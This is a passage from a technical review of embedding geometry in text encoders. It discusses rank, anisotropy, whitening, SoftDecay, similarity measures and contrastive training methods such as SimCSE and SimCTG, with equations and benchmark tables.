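The correlation in Phase 2 is weak evidence on its own. The phase is defined to end at the best score, so the score tends to rise during it, and anything that falls steadily over the same period will have a strong negative correlation with the score. A more direct test is to change the rank and measure the effect on the score.

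Jung and colleagues did this by adding a penalty to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}' = \mathcal{L} + \gamma \sum_j \lambda_j \log \lambda_j$$

The $\lambda_j$ are the squared singular values of a batch of length-1 vectors, scaled to add up to 1. The sum in the formula is their negative entropy, so a positive $\gamma$ should raise the rank. But positive values are labeled as lowering it, and the measured ranks did fall, so the printed formula probably has the wrong sign. The table shows scores on the STS-B development set, averaged over ten random seeds.

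| Push on rank in Phase 1 | Push on rank in Phase 2 | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 80.90 | 1.40 |
| Down | None | 81.35 | 1.28 |
| None | Up | 75.68 | 1.94 |
| None | Down | 84.03 | 0.42 |
| Up | Down | 84.19 | 0.33 |
| Down | Down | 84.13 | 0.44 |

Lowering the rank in Phase 2 improved results by about three points, and raising it worsened them by about five. In Phase 1 the penalty made little difference. The sizes of the two loss terms may explain why. The $\gamma$ chosen for BERT-base was 0.001, and the entropy of a batch of 64 is at most 4.16, so the penalty is never larger than about 0.004. That is negligible when the contrastive loss is above 1, as it can be at the start. Once positives have a cosine of 0.9 and negatives one of 0.1, the contrastive loss is about 0.000007, and the penalty can dominate.

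With the penalty, SimCSE's average score on seven STS benchmarks rose from 76.25 to 78.03, and its rank fell from 324 to 195. Part of the improvement may come from the learning rate, which was also lowered to a third of its usual value in that run. Four newer methods gained only 0.07 to 0.29 points, less than the variation in their scores between random seeds.

### Why image encoders behave differently

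Research on image encoders had suggested the opposite. Zhuo and colleagues (2023) found that rank falls quickly and then rises when image networks learn from scratch, and Garrido and colleagues (2023) found that a higher rank predicts better performance on later tasks. Jung and colleagues point out that BERT, by contrast, already has a wide range of linguistic abilities before contrastive training, but they offer no theory of why a lower rank then helps.

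One likely reason is that a pretrained model holds much information that has little to do with whether two sentences mean the same thing, and contrastive training can discard it. An image network that starts from random weights has no such information to lose. Small classifiers were trained to read linguistic properties from the sentence vectors at different stages. Their accuracy at identifying which words a sentence contains rose throughout, while their accuracy at detecting swapped words fell.

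Researchers usually evaluate an image encoder by fitting a classifier to its vectors. The classifier can ignore an unhelpful direction but cannot recover a missing one. Semantic textual similarity (STS) tests instead use the plain cosine between sentence vectors, so an unhelpful direction adds noise to the score. A lower rank can therefore improve STS results without making the vectors better for other uses.

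Further training can lower an encoder's anisotropy while barely changing its effective rank. In *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders*, Mohr, Dujany and colleagues (2026) trained all-mpnet-base-v2 further on 3.3 million dictionary pairs, each matching a term with a synonym or a definition. Anisotropy fell from 0.126 to 0.012, while the effective rank went from 247.0 to 247.2. Their starting anisotropy is higher than the near-zero value Xiao and colleagues found in the same encoder, possibly because dictionary terms and noun phrases are shorter than ordinary sentences.

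Most of the fall in anisotropy seems to depend on hard negatives, which are definitions altered by rule, for example by negating them. Without these, anisotropy ended at 0.166, slightly above where it began. That version also pooled over several layers, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of hard negatives, and each version was trained only once. The result makes sense given the loss functions. InfoNCE does not change if all cosines rise by the same amount, but the hard negatives went through a separate loss that is computed on each pair independently, so it can penalize a high cosine even when all the other cosines are high.

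### When the pretrained model starts from a poor position

A better language model is not always a better starting point for contrastive training. In *Neurograf v1*, Rotaru (2026) built a family of Romanian language models and turned two of them, with 160 million and 560 million parameters, into text encoders. Both had been trained on the same 131 billion tokens, and the larger one was clearly better at predicting text. The contrastive training used mean pooling and batches of 48 pairs.

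| | 160M model | 560M model |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of unrelated texts relative to matching texts, at the start | 75.3% | 98.2% |
| Picks the right partner out of 48, at the start | 29.2% | 18.8% |
| Steps before clear improvement | about 2,000 | about 3,000 |
| Picks the right partner, step 10,000 | 81.3% | 66.7% |
| Picks the right partner, step 100,000 | 96% | 98% |

The larger model initially gave unrelated texts almost the same similarity as matching ones. During the first few thousand steps, the similarities of matching and unrelated pairs could rise together, so training did not begin by pushing unrelated texts apart. The long plateau fits Li and colleagues' result that InfoNCE has no gradient when all vectors are identical, since nearly identical vectors produce only a weak gradient. The larger model eventually overtook the smaller one, but by then picking one text out of 48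 was too easy to show reliably which model was better.

Rotaru cautions that the ratio does not measure anisotropy directly, because it depends on the particular pairs. The comparison also does not show that larger models generally start from worse positions. It covers only two models, and the smaller had seen 791 tokens per parameter while the larger had seen 224, so the difference could come from the amount of training relative to size.

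### Changes in each property

The table sets out how each property changed in the encoders where researchers tracked it most closely.

| Property | Before | After | Encoder and study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine between random tokens | well above 0 | almost 0 | MPNet, Xiao and colleagues |
| Similarity within a sentence, corrected | much lower | 0.834 | MPNet, Xiao and colleagues |
| Top coordinate's share of self-similarity | 54.8% | 0.5% | MPNet, Xiao and colleagues |
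| Variation in word contributions explained by information gain | 0% | 32% | BERT with SimCSE, CLS pooling, Kurita and colleagues |
| Loss from mean pooling (SOCM) | 0.396 | 0.193 | BERT with SimCSE, mean pooling, Hara and colleagues |
| Rank | below its later peak | past its peak and declining | BERT with SimCSE, Jung and colleagues |
| Effective rank, second round of training | 247.0 | 247.2 | all-mpnet-base-v2, Mohr and colleagues |

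## Repairing the vectors after training

A researcher who finds a narrow cone or an outlier dimension can correct the vectors without retraining the encoder. The corrections in this section estimate a few properties of the vectors' overall distribution from a sample of texts, then apply the same transformation to every vector. They need no labels and little computing power. Most date from 2017 to 2022, when researchers often took text vectors straight from pretrained models such as BERT. They raised BERT's STS scores considerably, but they do much less for contrastively trained encoders.

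### Removing the mean and the strongest directions

Mu and Viswanath designed their correction, All-but-the-Top, for word vectors such as word2vec's:

1. Subtract the average vector $\mu$ from every vector.
2. Find the principal components of the result. The first, $u_1$, is the direction in which the vectors vary most, the second is the strongest direction at right angles to it, and so on.
3. Remove each vector's component along the first $D$ of these directions.

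$$x' = (x - \mu) - \sum_{i=1}^{D} \big(u_i \cdot (x - \mu)\big)\, u_i$$

Mu and Viswanath remove the $D$ strongest directions from the word vectors. Their rule of thumb is to set $D$ to about a hundredth of the number of dimensions, which would be 3 for word2vec and 8 for BERT. Data cleaning usually discards the weakest directions, but they justify removing the strongest by showing that the top two components largely encode how common a word is. When they averaged the corrected word vectors into sentence vectors, STS scores rose by 4% on average over 21 datasets.

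Subtracting the mean lowers the cosine between unrelated texts, but it does not always change which pairs look most similar. For vectors of length 1,

$$(x-\mu)\cdot(y-\mu) = x \cdot y - x\cdot\mu - y\cdot\mu + \lVert\mu\rVert^2$$

If $x\cdot\mu$ is the same for every text, subtracting the mean $\mu$ lowers every pair's score by the same amount and the ranking does not change. The ranking changes only if some texts lie closer to the mean than others. Those texts score fairly high against everything, and subtracting the mean removes that advantage.

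### Standardizing each coordinate

To handle outlier dimensions, Timkey and van Schijndel standardized every coordinate to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 so that none could dominate the cosine.

Standardization treats each coordinate separately, so it does not remove a dominant direction that runs diagonally across several of them. If two coordinates always have the same value, each has a variance of 1 after standardization, but all of their variance still lies along the diagonal between them.

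### BERT-flow

In *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020) blamed BERT's poor STS scores on word frequency. In BERT's table of input word vectors, the vectors of the 100 most common words have an average length of 0.95, compared with 1.45 for the rarest group. The vectors of rare words also lie further from their nearest neighbours. They suspect that this sparsity leaves "holes" in the space, where a vector has no clear meaning, and that the average of a sentence's token vectors can land in one.

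To remove holes in the distribution of sentence vectors, BERT-flow maps the vectors onto a normal distribution with equal variance in every direction, which has none. The mapping is a flow, a neural network whose input can be recovered exactly from its output. One of its building blocks splits a vector into two halves, keeps the first, and adds a function of it to the second. If the halves are 3 and 5 and the function doubles its input, the output is 3 and 11. Doubling the 3 again and subtracting the result from 11 recovers the 5.

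If $f^{-1}$ turns a sentence vector $u$ into a point $z$ of the normal distribution, training maximizes the average of

$$\log p(z) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f^{-1}(u)}{\partial u}\right|, \qquad z = f^{-1}(u)$$

The first term is highest when $z$ lies near the origin. The second measures how much the mapping expands or shrinks the space around $u$, and it stops the network from squeezing every sentence into the origin. BERT's weights stay frozen. The mapping loses no information because it is reversible.

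### Whitening

Su, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Whitening Sentence Representations for Better Semantics and Faster Retrieval*, found that a linear transformation does about as well as the flow. Whitening starts from the mean and the covariance matrix of $N$ sentence vectors, written as rows:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} x_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} (x_i - \mu)^\top (x_i - \mu)$$

One then factors the covariance matrix into $\Sigma = U \Lambda U^\top$, where the columns of $U$ are the principal components and the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ contains the variance along each. The corrected vector is

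$$\tilde{x} = (x - \mu)\,W, \qquad W = U\Lambda^{-1/2}$$

The matrix $U$ rotates the cloud so that its axes line up with the coordinates, and $\Lambda^{-1/2}$ divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. The new covariance matrix, $W^\top \Sigma W$, is the identity, so the variance is 1 in every direction. Variants such as ZCA whitening add a further rotation, which leaves all cosines unchanged and so should not affect an STS score.

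Keeping only the first $k$ columns of $W$ also shortens the vectors. When this cut BERT's vectors from 768 numbers to 256, the average STS score was 67.67, compared with 67.63 for whitening without the cut. Dropping the weakest 512 directions therefore did not lower the average score.

The result of whitening also depends on how one weights words when estimating the mean and covariance. Counting each vocabulary entry once gives "the" and a rare surname equal influence. *Zipfian Whitening* (2024) weights each word by its frequency instead. With Japanese word vectors, ordinary whitening left the score on a sentence similarity benchmark almost unchanged (55.81 before, 55.53 after), while the frequency-weighted version raised it to 65.56.

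### SoftDecay

Yan and colleagues argue that whitening goes too far, because it erases all differences in strength between directions, including those that the model learned. Their alternative, SoftDecay, changes the singular values of the matrix of vectors and keeps its directions. They require three properties of the function $f$ that transforms a singular value $\lambda$:

- $f'(\lambda) \geq 0$, so the singular values keep their order.
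- $f''(\lambda) \leq 0$, so the curve flattens and the gap between large and small values narrows.
- $f(\lambda_{\max}) \approx \lambda_{\max}$, so the largest value stays about the same.

They choose

$$f(x) = -\frac{\ln\big(1 - a(x + a)\big)}{a}, \qquad a < 0$$

and then multiply all the results by $\lambda_{\max}/f(\lambda_{\max})$, which restores the largest value exactly.

With $a = -1$, the function is the natural logarithm. Singular values of 100, 10 and 2 become 4.61, 2.30 and 0.69, and multiplying these by 21.7 gives 100, 50 and 15. The table compares this with the other corrections, assuming the vectors have a mean of zero.

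| Correction | Singular values | Top direction's share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100, 10, 2 | 99% |
| Removing the top component | 0, 10, 2 | 96% |
| SoftDecay, $a = -1$ | 100, 50, 15 | 79% |
| Whitening | all equal | 33% |

The example also shows a mistake in the derivation. Yan and colleagues want smaller singular values to gain at least as much as larger ones, and they present the second property as equivalent to this. Here the 10 gains 40 and the 2 gains only 13. The smaller value does gain more in proportion, and this flattens the spectrum.

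A more serious problem is that $f(x)$ is negative whenever $x$ is below $|a|$. Yan and colleagues use $a = -0.6$ for STS. With that setting and a largest singular value of 100, a singular value of 0.5 becomes −1.5 and one of 0.05 becomes −9.8. The minus sign reverses both directions, and the weaker one ends up with more influence than the stronger one, contrary to the purpose of the first property. Neither the published algorithm nor the appendix includes a step for handling negative values.

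How much this matters depends on which vectors are transformed together. On the STS benchmarks, Yan and colleagues transform all the sentence vectors at once, so a reversed direction is reversed for every sentence. The reversal changes no cosine, but the direction's exaggerated size still affects them. Singular values also grow with the number of sentences, so few are likely to fall below 0.6. In fine-tuning on other tasks, the method transforms the tokens of one text at a time. Small singular values are more likely there, and a direction could be reversed in one text but not in another.

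### STS scores after repair

The table gives BERT's average scores over seven STS benchmarks. The natural language inference (NLI) sentences come from a collection unrelated to the benchmarks.

| Correction | Sentences used for the estimates | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None, last layer only | none | 55.96 |
| None, first and last layers averaged | none | 62.97 |
| BERT-flow | NLI | 65.38 |
| Whitening | NLI | 67.63 |
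| Whitening | the benchmark's own | 69.21 |
| BERT-flow | the benchmark's own | 69.57 |
| Whitening, 256 dimensions | the benchmark's own | 69.91 |
| SoftDecay | the benchmark's own | 71.26 |

Yan and colleagues take their score for unmodified BERT, 62.97, from *WhiteningBERT*, in which Huang, Tang and colleagues (2021) found that averaging the first and last layers adds seven points by itself.

Yan and colleagues report only the NLI versions of BERT-flow and whitening, and SoftDecay scores 3.6 points higher than that version of whitening. But SoftDecay decomposes the same matrix that it transforms, so it uses the benchmark's sentences, though not their labels. Its lead over the versions of whitening and BERT-flow that also use those sentences is 1.4 points. SoftDecay also beat whitening by 1.3 to 2.3 points on three other models. ALBERT gained most from SoftDecay, rising from 51.87 to 64.06,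 but whitening alone raised it to 62.24.

These tests apply SoftDecay to pooled sentence vectors, one per text, so the gains come from correcting anisotropy between texts. The gains are not evidence that SoftDecay makes the tokens within a text less alike, although the paper presents it as a remedy for token uniformity.

A gain in STS scores is also weak evidence that a repair has uncovered hidden knowledge of meaning. Stankevičius and Lukoševičius (2025), in *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models*, applied similar corrections to sentence vectors made by averaging random token vectors, and the STS scores almost matched BERT's. Random token vectors carry no meaning, so their averages can reflect only which tokens two sentences share.

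### Does perfect isotropy destroy neighbourhoods?

Yan and colleagues attribute SoftDecay's lead over whitening to its effect on each sentence's neighbours. For each sentence, they find the 12 nearest neighbours before the correction and weight each by its closeness. They then measure how far the corrected vector lies from the weighted sum of its corrected neighbours. This distance was smaller for SoftDecay than for whitening on all seven benchmarks.

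The score does not measure neighbourhoods alone, however. The weights need not add up to 1, and halving the length of every corrected vector would cut the discrepancy by three quarters without changing which vectors are neighbours. SoftDecay's vectors are also close to isotropic. On STS-B, the average cosine between sentences fell from 0.62 to 0.03, and the top direction's share of variance fell from 63% to 2.5%.

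A simpler explanation is that whitening amplifies directions that contain mostly noise. In the example with 100, 10 and 2, whitening strengthens the weakest direction 50-fold relative to the strongest, and SoftDecay strengthens it 7.5-fold. This would also explain the good results of whitening with 256 dimensions, which discards the weakest directions instead of amplifying them.

### GLUE and the choice of $a$

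Yan and colleagues added SoftDecay to the last layer of three models and fine-tuned the weights and $a$ together on GLUE, a collection of labelled language tasks. DistilBERT is a six-layer version of BERT. The table gives the change in score, in points.

| Task | BERT | ALBERT | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (is the sentence grammatical?) | +0.27 | +2.44 | +0.13 |
| SST-2 (is the film review positive?) | +0.80 | −0.11 | +0.92 |
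| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | +1.20 | −0.49 | −0.25 |
| QNLI (does the passage answer the question?) | +0.73 | +0.25 | +1.15 |
| RTE (does one text imply the other?) | +3.25 | +1.80 | +2.53 |

Three of the 15 changes are negative and most of the others are small. The RTE gains are large in percentage points, but the RTE validation set has only 277 examples, so BERT's 3.25-point gain amounts to nine more correct answers.

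These scores also come from the validation sets, and Yan and colleagues searched for the starting value of $a$ separately for each task, among −0.2, −0.5 and −0.8. They do not say which data they used for the search. If it was the validation data, picking the best of three runs would by itself produce gains of this size on a small dataset. GLUE's hidden test sets avoid this problem. SoftDecay averaged 78.2 on them, against 76.7 for Sentence-BERT, but Yan and colleagues list no score for plain BERT there, so the gain from SoftDecay itself is unknown.

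The STS value of −0.6 came from a similar search over five values, again on unspecified data. This is a smaller concern because the same value was used for all the benchmarks and models, and Yan and colleagues report that the choice made little difference.

### Changing the comparison instead of the vectors

One can also keep the vectors and replace cosine similarity with another measure. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared 19 similarity measures on 19 encoders and seven datasets of sentence pairs. The best alternative to cosine overall was a rank-based measure, which replaces each coordinate with its rank within the vector and then correlates the two sets of ranks.

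The vectors (180, 1, −1, 0.5) and (180, −1, 1, −0.5) have a cosine of 0.9999, although they disagree in every coordinate except the first. Ranking the coordinates within each vector gives (4, 3, 1, 2) and (4, 1, 3, 2), which have a correlation of 0.2. The outlier still ranks highest, but the margin no longer matters. Among 768 coordinates, its influence on the rank correlation would be tiny.

Parupudi divided the encoders by the share of total variance in their most variable coordinate. For the nine encoders where this share exceeded 1%, the rank-based measure's correlation with human judgments or labels was on average 0.053 higher than the cosine's, which was only 0.324. GPT-2, with 41% of its variance in one coordinate, gained the most. On the other ten encoders, even the best alternative for each dataset beat the cosine by only 0.001, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

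Eight plain language models and one contrastively trained encoder, E5-Mistral, benefited from repairing the vectors. Ten models did not, including multilingual BERT, which has no dominant coordinate in its last layer. The shape of the vector cloud thus predicts the benefit better than the type of training does.

For the encoders that benefit, repairing the vectors works better than replacing cosine similarity with another measure. When Parupudi removed the top ten principal components, the average cosine similarity score on the nine encoders rose from 0.324 to 0.417, while the rank-based measure on the original vectors reached about 0.377. Removing ten random directions had almost no effect. On the ten well-spread encoders, removing the top ten components lowered the cosine similarity score by 0.014, so those directions contained useful information.

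Rank-based similarity can itself be treated as a repair of the vectors. The correlation between two lists of ranks equals the cosine between the lists after subtracting each list's average. A search engine could therefore store these centered ranks in place of the original vectors and keep using the cosine.

Ranking the coordinates also does little about a narrow cone that lies along many coordinates at once. If every vector shares a moderate offset in hundreds of coordinates, the offset largely determines the order of the coordinates, so unrelated texts have similar ranks. If the only problem is that unrelated texts score 0.75, a calibration curve is enough, because it maps raw scores onto a more natural scale without changing their order. Parupudi found that such a curve removed nearly all differences in calibration between the measures.

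### Repairs on contrastively trained encoders

Most text encoders in use today have had contrastive training, which already flattens much of the spectrum, so whitening helps them less. Huang and colleagues found early on that whitening added 4.8 points to BERT's STS average but only 0.15 to that of LaBSE, an encoder trained to place translations of the same sentence close together.

SoftDecay shows the same pattern. Yan and colleagues compared it with SimCSE, training both on the same data. Averaged over the seven benchmarks, SimCSE scored 73.9 and SoftDecay 73.8 with unsupervised training, and 80.0 and 81.0 with supervised training. Their unsupervised SimCSE score is also lower than the 76.25 that other studies report.

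Whitening can make such encoders worse. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, estimated the transformation from 100,000 Wikipedia samples and measured the correlation with human ratings on STS-B:

| Model | Average cosine before whitening | STS-B before | STS-B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 0.428 | 0.596 |
| BERT | 0.821 | 0.633 | 0.578 |
| SimCSE, from BERT | 0.386 | 0.840 | 0.786 |
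| SimCSE, from RoBERTa | 0.475 | 0.845 | 0.811 |

Whitening brought the average cosine of all four models to about 0.001, yet only GPT-2 improved. Ono and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia may differ too much from SimCSE's training texts. BERT's drop is harder to reconcile with the gains in the earlier studies. Those studies averaged two layers, whereas Ono and colleagues used only the last layer and estimated the transformation from different texts.

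Whitening harms classification more. Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu (2024), in *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs*, tested eight models on seven datasets, and whitening lowered the average accuracy of every model. The average fell from 81.67% to 77.61% for Sentence-BERT, from 84.45% to 77.29% for an OpenAI encoder, and from 81.45% to 66.24% for LLaMA, whose vectors have 4,096 dimensions.

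Part of the damage to the largest models probably comes from having too few sentences. If the number of sentences $N$ is no greater than the number of dimensions, whitening generally places them all at equal distances, with a cosine of $-1/(N-1)$ for every pair, so cosine similarity no longer separates similar sentences from dissimilar ones. LLaMA's accuracy on one dataset of 3,777 customer reviews fell from 90.36% to 60.80%, as one would expect if Forooghi and colleagues estimated the covariance matrix from those reviews.

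Whitening also hurt when the estimates came from 100,000 sentences, so sample size doesn't fully explain the harm. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, tested eight corrections on five contrastively trained encoders, using hundreds of tasks from the multilingual benchmark MMTEB. The table gives changes in average score, in percentage points. "Remove mean direction" means deleting each vector's component along the average vector and rescaling it to length 1.

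| Encoder | Length of the average vector | Remove mean direction | Subtract mean, remove top component | Whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5-large-instruct | 0.85 | +0.62 | +0.56 | −5.18 |
| Snowflake-m | 0.76 | +0.69 | +0.87 | −0.64 |
| BGE-base | 0.59 | +0.23 | +0.26 | −1.79 |
| Nomic v1 | 0.59 | +0.08 | +0.07 | −0.70 |
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.19 | −0.05 | −0.02 | −0.64 |

These encoders output vectors of length 1, so the average cosine between random texts is about the square of the value in the second column. For E5-large-instruct the average cosine is 0.72, which means the vectors still lie in a very narrow cone, and correcting this gains about half a point.

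In a larger test on classification tasks, removing the mean direction also clearly improved 29 of 38 encoders and made none clearly worse. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that they added encoders with long average vectors after noticing that these benefited most, so the count overstates how often the correction would help encoders in general.

One of their controls suggests where the gain comes from. For E5-large-instruct, subtracting the mean raised the average score by only 0.07 points, but subtracting it and then rescaling the vectors to length 1 raised it by 0.59. Rescaling cannot change a cosine, so the two versions score the same on tasks that rank texts by cosine. The difference must come from tasks whose scoring depends on vector length, such as those that train a classifier on the vectors.

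Repairs are still useful when vectors come directly from a general language model, for instance because no trained encoder exists for the language or task. Removing the mean and a few top principal components is then a reasonable first step. For a contrastively trained encoder, removing the mean direction takes little computation and occasionally helps, but full whitening is a poor default.

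## Changing the training to prevent collapse

Repairs after training can only transform the vectors that an encoder already produces. Researchers have also tried to prevent collapse during training by changing the loss, the examples it compares or the layers of the network. Most of these methods date from 2021 to 2023 and use BERT-sized models that newer encoders have since outperformed. Their scores are out of date, but the comparisons still show how much a single change to the training affects the same model.

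### SimCSE

SimCSE, the baseline for several later methods, encodes each sentence twice with different dropout and treats the two embeddings as a positive pair. Gao and colleagues trained it on a million Wikipedia sentences in batches of 64, at a temperature of 0.05. It averages 76.25 on the seven STS benchmarks, about four points above the best earlier unsupervised method.

They also tried other ways of making a positive and scored each on the STS-B development set:

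| Positive | Score |
|---|---|
| The same sentence with different dropout | 82.5 |
| The sentence with 10% cropped off | 77.8 |
| One word replaced by a synonym | 77.4 |
| One word deleted | 75.9 |
| The next sentence in the text | 67.1 |
| 15% of the words replaced by BERT's guesses | 62.2 |

Even small edits to a sentence can change its meaning, and the loss then pulls together vectors that ought to differ. Dropout avoids this by changing the vector without editing the sentence.

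The dropout rate matters less than whether the two passes differ. Encoders trained with rates between 0.05 and 0.2 all score above 80, but when Gao and colleagues kept the rate at 0.1 and used the same dropout mask for both passes, the score fell to 43.6. They attribute the drop to the two vectors of a pair being identical. The vectors are also identical without dropout, though, and that encoder scores 71.1. A shared mask probably does extra harm because the other sentences in the batch have different masks, so the encoder can tell sentences apart by their masks and lower the loss without learning anything about meaning.

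The supervised version of SimCSE trains on natural language inference datasets, in which people wrote one sentence that follows from a given sentence and one that contradicts it. The first serves as the positive and the second as a hard negative. Entailment pairs alone gave 84.9 on the development set, and adding the contradictions raised this to 86.2. The average over the seven benchmarks was 81.6.

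With equal numbers of pairs, training on the inference data gave a score of 84.1, against 81.8 for duplicate questions. Gao and colleagues point out that the two sentences of an entailment pair have a word overlap of 39%, compared with 60% for the questions. An encoder that only matches words will therefore do worse on the entailment pairs. The drawback of the supervised method is that it needs about 314,000 labelled pairs.

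### Whitening during training

*WhitenedCSE* (Zhuo, Sun and colleagues, 2023) adds a whitening step to SimCSE between BERT's CLS vector and the contrastive loss, even though whitening and the loss both spread vectors out.

Whitening all 768 coordinates together hurts performance, because 64 sentences are too few to estimate the full covariance matrix. Zhuo, Sun and colleagues therefore shuffle the coordinates, divide them into small groups, whiten each group separately and restore the original order. Each shuffle gives a slightly different vector for the same sentence, so repeating the step provides more positives with little extra computation. The table shows the average over the seven STS benchmarks.

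| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| SimCSE | 76.25 |
| SimCSE with three positives from dropout | 76.37 |
| Whitening all coordinates, PCA | 68.55 |
| Whitening all coordinates, ZCA | 72.11 |
| Whitening in fixed groups | 77.47 |
| Whitening in shuffled groups, two positives | 77.81 |
| Whitening in shuffled groups, three positives | 78.78 |

The extra rotation in ZCA whitening doesn't change the distances or cosine similarities between finished vectors, but it matters during training. PCA whitening can swap or flip its axes from one batch to the next, so the next layer receives coordinates whose meaning keeps changing. This probably explains the 3.6-point gap between the two methods.

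The best version does very little whitening. According to the formula, it has 384 groups, though the text also gives 384 as the group size. If the formula is right, each group contains two coordinates, and each shuffle decorrelates only 384 of the nearly 295,000 pairs. The step mainly gives every coordinate a variance of 1, so that none can dominate the cosine, and the shuffling adds mild noise. The gain is therefore weak evidence that removing correlations between dimensions helps.

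The same recipe raised BERT-large from 78.41 to 79.97 and RoBERTa from 76.57 to 78.22. On seven classification tasks, it improved BERT's average accuracy by only 0.59 points.

### Decorrelation in place of negatives

Other losses drop the negatives and prevent collapse by acting on the coordinates. *Barlow Twins*, which began as a method for images, takes two versions of each item in a batch and computes $C_{jk}$, the correlation between coordinate $j$ of the first version and coordinate $k$ of the second. The loss is

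$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_j (1 - C_{jj})^2 + \lambda \sum_j \sum_{k \neq j} C_{jk}^2$$

The first term makes each coordinate agree across the two versions. It also rules out complete collapse, because a coordinate that never varies has no correlation with anything. The second term keeps coordinates from repeating each other, which works against dimensional collapse. VICReg, a related method, uses separate terms for the distance between the two versions, the variance of each coordinate, and the covariance between coordinates.

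*Non-contrastive sentence representations via self-supervision* (2023) and *UNSEE* (2024) both adapt these losses to sentence encoders. The former describes them as "dimension contrastive" and SimCSE as sample contrastive. The two kinds of loss are close relatives. If $H$ has one row per text, then

$$\sum_{i,j} (HH^\top)_{ij}^2 = \sum_{k,l} (H^\top H)_{kl}^2$$

The left side is the sum of squared similarities between texts, and the right side is the sum of squared similarities between coordinates. If the diagonal entries are fixed, lowering the sum of squared off-diagonal entries on one side lowers it by the same amount on the other.

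Small batches limit this approach as well, because the correlation matrix of 64 sentences can't equal the 768-dimensional identity matrix that the loss targets. Even in the best case, the typical correlation between two different coordinates is about 0.12, so no encoder can remove the part of the loss caused by the small batch.

### Intermediate layers as negatives

Chen and colleagues noticed that SimCSE's sentence vectors hardly change in the last layers. The vectors from two neighbouring layers usually have a cosine similarity above 0.9. This is the second phenomenon that they call oversmoothing. Their method, SSCL, adds the sentence's own vector from an earlier layer to the loss as a negative, which pushes the final vector away from it.

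One extra negative can have a large effect on the loss. If the positive has a cosine of 0.95, the 63 other sentences have a cosine of 0.1, and the temperature is 0.05, the loss is about 0.000003, so almost nothing is left to learn. Adding a negative from layer 11 with a cosine of 0.9 raises the loss to 0.31. Once training has pushed that cosine down to 0.6, the loss is below 0.001 again. SSCL therefore mostly forces the last layer's output to differ from that of the layer before it.

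Using layer 11's vectors as negatives raised the STS average from 76.25 to 77.80, and adding layer 10's raised it to 77.90. The method needs no extra pass through the encoder because BERT already computes these intermediate vectors. It reached its best score after only 1,500 steps.

The gain for BERT-large is harder to judge. Chen and colleagues report a rise from 77.53 to 79.69, but other studies give 78.41 for the same SimCSE baseline. Measured against that baseline, the gain is 1.3 points instead of 2.2.

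On the STS-B test sentences, SSCL also visibly lowered the average cosine similarity between a sentence's tokens in layers 11 and 12. In SimCSE's last layer, this average is above 0.9. Chen and colleagues aimed only to reduce similarity between layers, and they suggest that token similarity fell too because pooling ties the sentence vector to its tokens. They see uniform tokens as a flaw that leads to worse sentence vectors.

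Their experiment does not show that the change in token similarity caused the change in STS scores. Both changed when they added the negative, and either could have changed without the other. Their case against similar layers is also incomplete, because removing the last two layers from SimCSE lowered its STS-B score from 76.85 to 70.45. Those layers improve the score even though their outputs look nearly the same.

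SSCL is weaker without dropout positives. It raised the score of plain BERT with CLS pooling from 46.70 to 62.42, while whitening reached 66.28 without any training. The 62.42 came from vectors shortened to 256 dimensions, and the full 768 dimensions gave 58.83.

### Pushing tokens apart in a decoder

A loss can also act on tokens directly. Su, Lan and colleagues (2022), in *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation*, do this for GPT-2, a decoder whose output vectors within a sentence have cosines above 0.95. They believe that this similarity makes the model repeat itself. Their method, SimCTG, adds the following term to the usual loss for predicting the next word, where $m$ is the number of tokens:

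$$\frac{1}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \max\{0,\ \rho - 1 + \cos(h_i, h_j)\}$$

With the margin $\rho$ set to 0.5, a pair of tokens with a cosine similarity of 0.95 adds 0.45 to the loss and a pair below 0.5 adds nothing, so the term stops pushing tokens apart once they are moderately different.

After fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, token similarity was clearly lower in the output layer and about the same in the layers before it. Perplexity fell from 24.32 to 23.82, an improvement of about 2%. Every margin from 0.1 to 1.0 beat ordinary fine-tuning, and 0.5 worked best.

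The training alone hardly reduced repetition. When the model always picked the most likely next word, 69% of two-token sequences in its text were repeats before the change and 67% after it. The large improvement needed a new way of choosing words as well, called contrastive search. It scores each of the eight most likely tokens $v$ by

$$0.6 \cdot \max_j \cos(h_v, h_j) \quad \text{subtracted from} \quad 0.4 \cdot p(v)$$

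where $p(v)$ is the model's probability for the token and $h_j$ runs over the tokens already in the text. With this search, repeats fell to 44% for the ordinary model and to 3.9% for SimCTG, which matches human text. The penalty can only distinguish between candidates if the vectors differ, so the training and the search depend on each other.

SimCTG mostly corrects anisotropy. In GPT-2's last layer, words from the same sentence are no more alike than random words, so the tokens of one text are similar because all tokens are similar. Results from a Chinese GPT-2 support this reading, since its vectors were already close to isotropic and contrastive search improved its dialogue without any contrastive training. The method does not carry over directly to text encoders, which produce one vector per text and do not choose a next word.

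### ContraNorm

In *ContraNorm*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023) build the correction into the network as an extra layer. They start by measuring token similarity in BERT on STS-B. The similarity between tokens' attention patterns is about 0.8 or higher in the deeper layers, but the similarity between token vectors mostly stays below 0.5. They conclude that similarity scores miss part of the problem, because the effective rank of the token vectors still falls with depth, meaning that the tokens vary along fewer and fewer directions.

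Guo and colleagues do not subtract the mean, however, so BERT's outlier dimensions are another possible cause of the falling rank.

ContraNorm takes the part of the contrastive loss that spreads vectors and applies it to the tokens of one text, with $h_i$ as the vector of token $i$:

$$L = \sum_i \log \sum_j e^{h_i \cdot h_j / \tau}$$

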